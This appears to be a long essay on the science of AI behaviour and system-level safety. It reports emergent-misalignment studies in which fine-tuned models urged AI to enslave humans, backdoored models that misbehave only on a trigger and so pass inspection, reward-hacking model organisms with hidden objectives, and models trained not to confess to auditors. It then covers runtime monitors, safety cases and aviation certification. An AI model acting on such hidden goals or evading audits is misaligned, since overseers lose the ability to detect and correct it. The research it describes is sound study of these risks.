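In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a separate science of how AI systems behave. They argued that the engineers who build these systems mostly check whether the systems do their intended job, and are rarely trained in the experimental methods of the behavioural sciences. Companies also keep much of their code and data secret.

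The proposal borrows four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. The table applies them to a bird's song and to a chatbot that flatters its users.

| Question | Bird's song | Chatbot's flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces it now? | Nerves and muscles | Activations inside the network |
| Development: how did this individual acquire it? | Listening to adult birds | Training that rewarded answers people liked |
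| Function: why does it persist? | It attracts mates | Users come back, so the company keeps the model |
| Evolution: what did earlier generations pass on? | The songs of ancestral species | Data and methods reused from older models |

A complete explanation needs all four answers. Developers who know only the mechanism might remove flattery from one model and see it return in the next, because users still reward it. The comparison with animals is limited, because a bird passes its genes only to its own offspring, whereas a software update can give a new behaviour to millions of driverless cars at once.

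Trained models are easier to experiment on than animals in several ways. A researcher can reload the same weights before every trial, so earlier trials have no effect on later ones, whereas a biologist cannot make a bird unhear a song. The researcher can also record every activation. To test the effect of one part of the training data, the researcher can train two models that differ only in that part, while a biologist cannot raise the same bird twice.

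However, repeating the training of a large model is expensive. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments with five random seeds for each version of models with 7 to 20 billion weights but, because of computing costs, only one for models with 70 billion. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's model lose most of these advantages.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

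The best-known experiment of this kind began with an accidental discovery. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for help with a program and receives code that contains a security flaw, with no warning about it. The flaw might, for instance, let any visitor to a website read its password file.

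The fine-tuning examples contained only programming, but the models also gave harmful answers to questions about other subjects. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they answered a question about humans and AI by proposing that AI enslave humans. They recommended fraud or violence to someone who wanted quick money, and often named Hitler or Stalin as inspiring historical figures. Evans said the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model pursues or promotes things its developers and users would reject.

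The control conditions narrow down the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect. Insecure code is not enough either, since a model trained on the same insecure answers showed no misalignment if the users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The misaligned model apparently learned something from the combination of flawed code and an unsuspecting user.

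The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, meaning one that complies with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often but did worse on several tests, including tests of deception and truthfulness, so it had not simply stopped refusing. Finally, the team trained models to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a certain trigger. These models behaved badly on other subjects too, but only when the trigger was present, so an inspector who did not know the trigger would have passed them.

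Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. But nobody had requested even that 6%. Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various possible results, and the researchers rated the actual ones highly surprising. Anyone can calculate how training the one-weight model y = wx at x = 1 will change its answer at x = 2, but these specialists, who knew how the training worked, had not foreseen even the kind of change it would cause in the team's experiment.

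### A villain in the training data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training data on other subjects also caused it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other fields. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone short of money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

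In these experiments, GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers that a language model had been instructed to write, so it might have picked up a general malice from their wording. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader only scores them. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A score carries very little information, so this result suggests that training brought out something already in the model.

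Researchers ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that made it misaligned, and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features had become more active. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly affected misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

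One possible explanation is that a model trained to predict vast amounts of text also learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. When the training examples contain bad advice, imitating a villain reduces the model's error because it makes bad advice more likely. The model then acquires the villain's other habits too. A "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned reasoning models.

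Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the source of such features in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They found that the fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

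The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning breaks the controls developers added after the first stage of training and the model reverts to its earlier behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which fits this explanation, though they warn that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version had still been trained to be helpful, so the post's explanation could be partly right. However, the persona explanation has better support because researchers can strengthen or weaken the effect.

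Newell and Simon admired short, general laws such as the germ theory of disease. From that theory, doctors knew what kind of cause to look for, though they could not be sure of always finding it. The persona explanation could become such a law for fine-tuning, but developers cannot yet use it to predict how much misalignment a given set of examples will cause. Models trained on different wrong answers also misbehave in different ways, and none of these patterns of misbehaviour matches a single feature.

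### Which models, and when

Later experiments show that the effect of training on insecure code varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on the insecure code, and trained matching models on secure code. They had each model complete 240 sentences three times, and used a language model to score the results from 0 to 10. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, did so with both random seeds.

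The size at which models become misaligned varies between experiments, however. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Edward Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5, misalignment appeared at 32 billion weights but hardly at all at 14 billion. The method of fine-tuning matters too. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. The rank of these additions determines how many independent directions of change they allow. In the same paper, as the rank rose from 1 to 64, the share of misaligned answers among coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. A team that tested only the smaller model or the higher rank might have concluded that there was no effect.

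Schreiber and Goldstein also examined when misalignment appears. They saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during about 40 steps of fine-tuning. At each checkpoint they measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code and compared its completions with those of the model trained on secure code. The table shows the last checkpoint at which they found no statistically significant misalignment.

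| Model | Seed | Last step without significant misalignment | Share of coding skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed had almost finished learning its task by step 8. Its score then fell sharply and ended 3.06 points below the secure-code model's. This model and three others that became misaligned with one seed learned an average of 93% of the skill before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early.

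This useful advice came from watching training, and nobody could have derived it from the finished weights. But the last safe step was 24 in one run of Qwen3-235B and 12 in the other, though the two runs differed only in their random seed. Developers would therefore have to find the stopping point by testing each run for a problem they already suspected. Stopping early also did not always remove the problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained one.

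Researchers use checkpoints to follow the first and longest stage of training. In 2023 Stella Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a family of language models with 154 checkpoints each, so that anyone could study when an ability appears and which text the model had been trained on by then.

When fine-tuning makes a model misaligned, some questions provoke far more misaligned answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. This comes closer to a forecast, but an engineer would still want to know before training whether the model will become misaligned at all.

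### Auditors and planted flaws

Biologists learn a great deal from a few convenient species, such as fruit flies and mice. AI researchers similarly train "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can test whether an inspection method finds it.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, reported an auditing game based on this idea. They gave a model documents about imaginary errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to produce whatever it had learned would score well with reward models.

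Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts and examined the model's features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective. The result is encouraging for inspectors with full access, but because only one team had restricted access, it is unclear how much of its failure was due to the restriction and how much to skill or luck.

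Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

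The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another language model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse. They helped somewhat with the easier models, but one that steered models toward honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

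In the auditing game, by contrast, access to the model's internals was associated with success. This may be because the teams in that game were people who also had the training data, whereas the AuditBench auditor was a small model with a limited budget. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools produced good evidence that the auditor then failed to use, so the AuditBench results may understate how useful those tools are.

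### Do the findings carry over?

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and results from AuditBench support this worry. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but it gave only modest improvements on models trained on conversations, and these largely disappeared with stronger training against confessing. A tool whose success depends on how a flaw was planted may not work on a flaw that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues admit that their search was also fairly easy, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was and it appeared often after a short period of training.

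Model organisms are still useful for testing auditors in a way that natural flaws cannot replace. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model has no flaws or the auditor missed them. A planted flaw can at least reveal a bad auditor. Some experiments also come closer to natural conditions. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models became more deceptive but not broadly malicious. One of them scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic-persona feature was more active.

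Unlike a measurement of steel, a result about GPT-4o may also fail to hold for the next model, just as it did not hold for most of the 12 open models. So far, explanations have held up better across models than percentages have. Vetter and colleagues found persona features in four other models more than a year after Wang and colleagues described them in GPT-4o.

Small changes to an experiment can produce a finding or remove it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty examples of safe advice restored good behaviour, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned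 the model again.

Wang and colleagues had also reported that 35 small training steps on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues' result on a much smaller model does not refute this, but it shows why such claims need a control for length. Rao's team found the problem because they could repeat the experiment with only length changed.

Words such as "persona", "toxic" and "deceptive" raise a different problem because they come from descriptions of people. Rahwan and colleagues warn against treating machines too much like humans or animals, since machines may behave unlike either. "Toxic persona" is shorthand for a direction in the network's activations, and the evidence for it is how the network's behaviour changes when researchers add or subtract that direction. A reader who takes the term to mean a character inside the network will expect more consistent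 behaviour than anyone has measured.

Researchers do not even agree on how to measure misalignment. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent toward people or promotes illegal or unethical acts, which excludes a wish for more power, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein include power-seeking among their eight categories. Schreiber and Goldstein also report rates of 6% and 20% for the same model, depending on the questions used. Different definitions add to this variation.

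### Learning to measure

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should learn from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure disputed concepts. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, say that evaluators should explicitly define what they will measure before writing tests of broad ideas such as "reasoning" or "fairness", but often don't. When they do, readers can dispute the definition separately from the score.

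Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, say that a mature science of evaluation would need theories that lead to testable hypotheses, measurements that give consistent results and apply outside the laboratory, and practitioners who keep improving their instruments. They mainly contrast this with benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that become much less useful within months.

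Experience in older fields suggests that tests of AI should track what happens in real use, and that monitoring should continue after release. For example, when reports from doctors and patients revealed that COVID-19 vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation, regulators issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Monitoring an AI model might similarly show that people often misunderstand its code even when the code is correct, and developers could then add a test of readability.

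The second lesson is to refine measurements over time. Early thermometers gave different readings until their makers found a reliable liquid, and calibrating them led to a better understanding of temperature. This precedent may not apply to "reasoning" or "alignment". Temperature turned out to be a single quantity that different instruments could measure, but each of these may be a loose collection of abilities and habits, in which case better instruments will not make the readings agree.

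The third lesson is to fund institutions for testing, as the United States did when it set up agencies to test medicines and cars. In 2022, running HELM, a large set of language-model tests, on 30 models cost 38,000 dollars in fees and used about 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Evaluators have to pay again to test each new model.

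## Safety arguments for the whole system

The owner of the tank can accept a trained controller that nobody fully understands if a mechanical relief valve opens whenever the controller lets the liquid get too hot. Safety engineers often ask what harm the whole installation could do and what would prevent it, and they need to know only enough about each part to answer those questions. Several researchers and regulators want to treat trained models the same way.

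### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm. Engineers assess the risk by combining the hazard's severity with its probability. For example, liquid above 90 °C is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often the liquid gets that hot and whether it would scald someone or only spoil a batch. A component can fail without creating a hazard, as when a cooling valve jams open and may only waste water.

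The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents can happen even when every part does what its specification requires. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Investigators concluded that sensors on its legs had probably sent a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which was normal for such sensors. The programmers had been told that this signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so their software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres up.

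Kroll and colleagues, who build on Leveson's work, apply the same reasoning to AI. A model's benchmark scores and robustness to altered inputs matter, but they are properties of one component and don't show that a hospital using the model is safe. A component's good record in one system also may not carry over to another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

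Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that people want. She regards alignment as one more system requirement, and a system can do harm while meeting its requirements. For example, a driverless car must move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would make another driver brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers find the second requirement by asking what could go wrong while the car carries out the first.

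### From operating conditions to requirements

Khlaaf's procedure begins with an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions under which a system is designed to work. The idea comes from driverless cars, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow.

Assessors then look for hazards within that domain. They consider who uses the system, where its data come from, which groups it might treat worse and what the organisation could lose. They grade each hazard by severity and frequency, then add safety requirements and grade it again until the remaining risk is tolerable. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data don't properly represent some groups of patients. A clinic could respond by demanding better data or by narrowing the domain.

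The first step of this procedure is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Khlaaf calls evaluating their risks "intractable" because they have so many possible applications. She recommends a separate assessment for each intended use, and points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

This is good advice for a hospital that buys a model for one job. It helps the developer of a public chatbot much less, because users choose what to use the chatbot for. The maker of a driverless car can program it not to start in snow. A chatbot's developer can forbid medical questions in the terms of use, but the model will still give fluent answers to many of them.

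### Summarising medical notes

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes for the next doctor on duty. The hospital limits the domain to typed English notes from adult wards, and to doctors who can open the originals. It excludes any use of the summary to set a dose.

One hazard is that a doctor treats an allergic patient without knowing about the allergy, which could be fatal. Suppose the hospital produces 200 summaries a day, 10% of patients have a serious allergy, the model leaves out 1% of these allergies, and doctors overlook one omission in ten. The hazard then occurs

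200 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02

times a day, or about seven times a year.

The hospital can reduce this risk without understanding the model any better. It can have an ordinary program copy the allergy field from each patient's record to the top of the summary. Another program could compare every drug and dose in the summary with the notes and withhold the summary if they don't match.

These programs can't help with an allergy recorded only in a paragraph of text, such as a nurse's note that an antibiotic once made the patient's throat swell. If 5% of serious allergies are recorded only in this way, and the model still misses 1% of them, the hazard now occurs about once every three years. But these allergies may be harder for the model to detect. If it misses 20% of them, the rate is back to seven a year.

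The hospital therefore still needs a probability of failure for the model. Khlaaf's framework doesn't supply one, and she describes finding it for AI systems as an open problem. The hospital would have to test the model on its own patient notes, including enough with buried allergies to measure the failure rate on those separately.

The figure for the doctors is also doubtful, because they may check the notes less carefully after months of good summaries. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns in a conference paper on its approach to AI that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

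### A simple controller in reserve

With runtime assurance, engineers let a complicated component run a system while a much simpler one monitors it. They check the simple component thoroughly, and it takes over if the system is about to leave its safe limits. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. American F-16 fighters have had a similar safeguard since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, a program takes control from the pilot and pulls up.

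The trained controller could set the tank's cooling valve to any position until the sensor reads 89 °C. A few lines of ordinary code would then open the valve fully. By the same calculation as for the two-unit controller, the water would never exceed 89.86 °C, but here the limit holds for any network, including one with billions of weights.

The method needs a limit that instruments can measure, an action that makes the system safe, and enough time to take it. With a heater ten times as powerful, the water could warm by 3.6 °C instead of 0.36 °C while the valve opened. If the sensor could read up to 0.5 °C too low, the simple code would have to take over at 85.9 °C. If the tank normally ran between 84 and 88 °C, the simple code would control it much of the time, leaving little reason to have the trained controller. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its reserve controller must be able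 to fly it.

A chatbot's answers usually have no defined safety limit. For example, no instrument measures whether medical advice is dangerous. A second language model can check the answers and catch many bad ones, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Agents are easier to restrict in some ways. An ordinary program can block every payment above 100 dollars or stop an agent from changing files outside one folder. The program can't check whether a 90-dollar payment is a mistake, but the owner knows that no single payment will exceed 100 dollars.

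### Building a safety case

A safety case combines all of this into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. People writing a safety case usually start with one main claim and divide it into smaller claims that together imply it. They continue until they can support each claim with evidence.

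For the tank with the reserve controller, the main claim is that the water stays below 90 °C in this factory. It might rest on these smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor reads at most 0.5 °C below the hottest water | Calibration records and measurements throughout the tank |
| The reserve code orders the valve to open at every reading of 89 °C or more | A proof and tests |
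| The valve opens within 30 seconds | Timed trials and maintenance records |
| The heater supplies at most 50 kilowatts, and the open valve removes more | A calculation and a trial at full heat |
| Nothing else can overheat the water | A hazard analysis by people who know the factory |

None of these claims refers to the trained controller's weights. The last is hardest to support, because no test can show that the list of hazards is complete.

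Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the accident for the government and found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up over the preceding years, had missed the danger. This was partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe.

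*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

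*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes how a safety case for a training run should work. The case covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model and how it monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

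The dissenting report addresses the weakness Haddon-Cave found, because its author has no reason to assume the system is safe. But the author and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, so much depends on how freely the auditors can check the evidence. The guidelines are also narrow. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company.

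The incidents of 2026 showed that developers can't assume isolation alone will contain a capable model. OpenAI accepted this in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, and said it had introduced safety cases.

### Rules for cars and aircraft

Regulators already require arguments of this kind for aircraft, but these arguments have traditionally relied on readable software. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must trace what their software does to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. According to the slides in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), by a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, nobody can trace a trained model's detailed design directly to its requirements.

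A common check on software tests, measuring how much of the program they exercise, also fails for neural networks. To cover all of the tank's control program, tests must include readings that open the valve and readings that close it. In a neural network, every input passes through the same calculation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, from which engineers learn almost nothing about the network.

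ISO 26262 leaves car makers with a similar gap. Its supplement for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, came out in late 2024, and Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) summarises what it adds. The table compares ISO/PAS 8800 with the two main efforts in aviation.

| Document | Evidence in place of tracing each line | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | Stated operating conditions, enforced while driving; quality and origin of the data; measured safety in representative conditions | Published |
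| EASA's guidance, for aviation | Stated operating conditions; representative data; tests on independent data; limits on errors with new inputs; a record of how each version was trained; monitoring in use | Guidance in use, rules proposed |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, for aircraft and air traffic control | Requirements for the whole system; data quality; performance at set thresholds; a controlled development process | Draft |

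Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, inspectors trace a model's history from the raw data through each training run to the installed version, whereas they once traced a requirement to a line of code. This can help them find the cause of a fault, such as a batch of wrong labels. But they can't use it to predict what the model will do, so EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how well the model generalises to new data. Theory rarely gives a useful bound for a large network, so developers have to rely on the 3/n rule, which holds only for new cases of the same kind as the test cases.

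Both aviation efforts begin with systems whose failure would do limited damage. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The draft standard goes no higher than level C, and EASA initially rules out levels A and B. The committee cites the novelty of the technology, but lower levels also require far less testing. Regulators usually allow a failure with level C consequences about once in 100,000 flight hours, so 300,000 hours without one would support a claim that the system meets that limit. At level A, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would require three billion hours without a failure.

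The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It is at level D, and pilots can ignore its advice. Collins submitted a description of the operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results, and Collins and the agency agreed on how such evidence could meet the rules. Engineers can check the network's answers against the slower conventional calculation it replaces, but they have no such calculation for recognising pedestrians.

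The joint committee had aimed to publish its standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also proposed guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations in which no human may be present, which goes well beyond systems that suggest an altitude and let the pilot ignore it.

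### How new is the problem?

Kroll and colleagues argue that established ideas about safety still apply to AI systems, which they describe as "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". They support this with past disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisations involved did not act on the warning. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted the incidents, partly because they trusted its design too much.

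Kroll and colleagues include constant rush, weak internal controls and managers who don't want bad news among the causes. A regulator can look for all of these at an AI company without examining the model's weights. They also prefer to design hazards out rather than add controls to catch them. A hospital could do this by giving its summariser no means of ordering drugs.

They are right that developers can't excuse poor management by pointing to the opacity of their models, but the argument is less convincing as a claim about assessment in general. Engineers could cool a shuttle seal, measure how slowly it sprang back and estimate the temperature at which it would become dangerous. The difficulty was getting managers to listen. With a trained model, managers may listen carefully and still not learn which inputs cause trouble, because the engineers don't know either.

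Kroll and colleagues come close to describing this difficulty when they warn that treating a large model as a single component only appears to simplify a system, because the model combines many components, inputs and human decisions. An analyst using Leveson's method looks for danger in the way parts interact, but here the analyst can't separate many of the interactions.

A safety argument for the whole system still needs some limit on the model's failures, but it doesn't need to describe the model's reasoning. For the tank, it is enough that the worst the network can do is leave the valve shut until the reserve code takes over. For an agent, blocking large payments limits the loss from any single payment. The hospital needs a measured rate of missed allergies, because it wants the model to find what matters in pages of free text, and no simple program can take over that job when the model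 fails.
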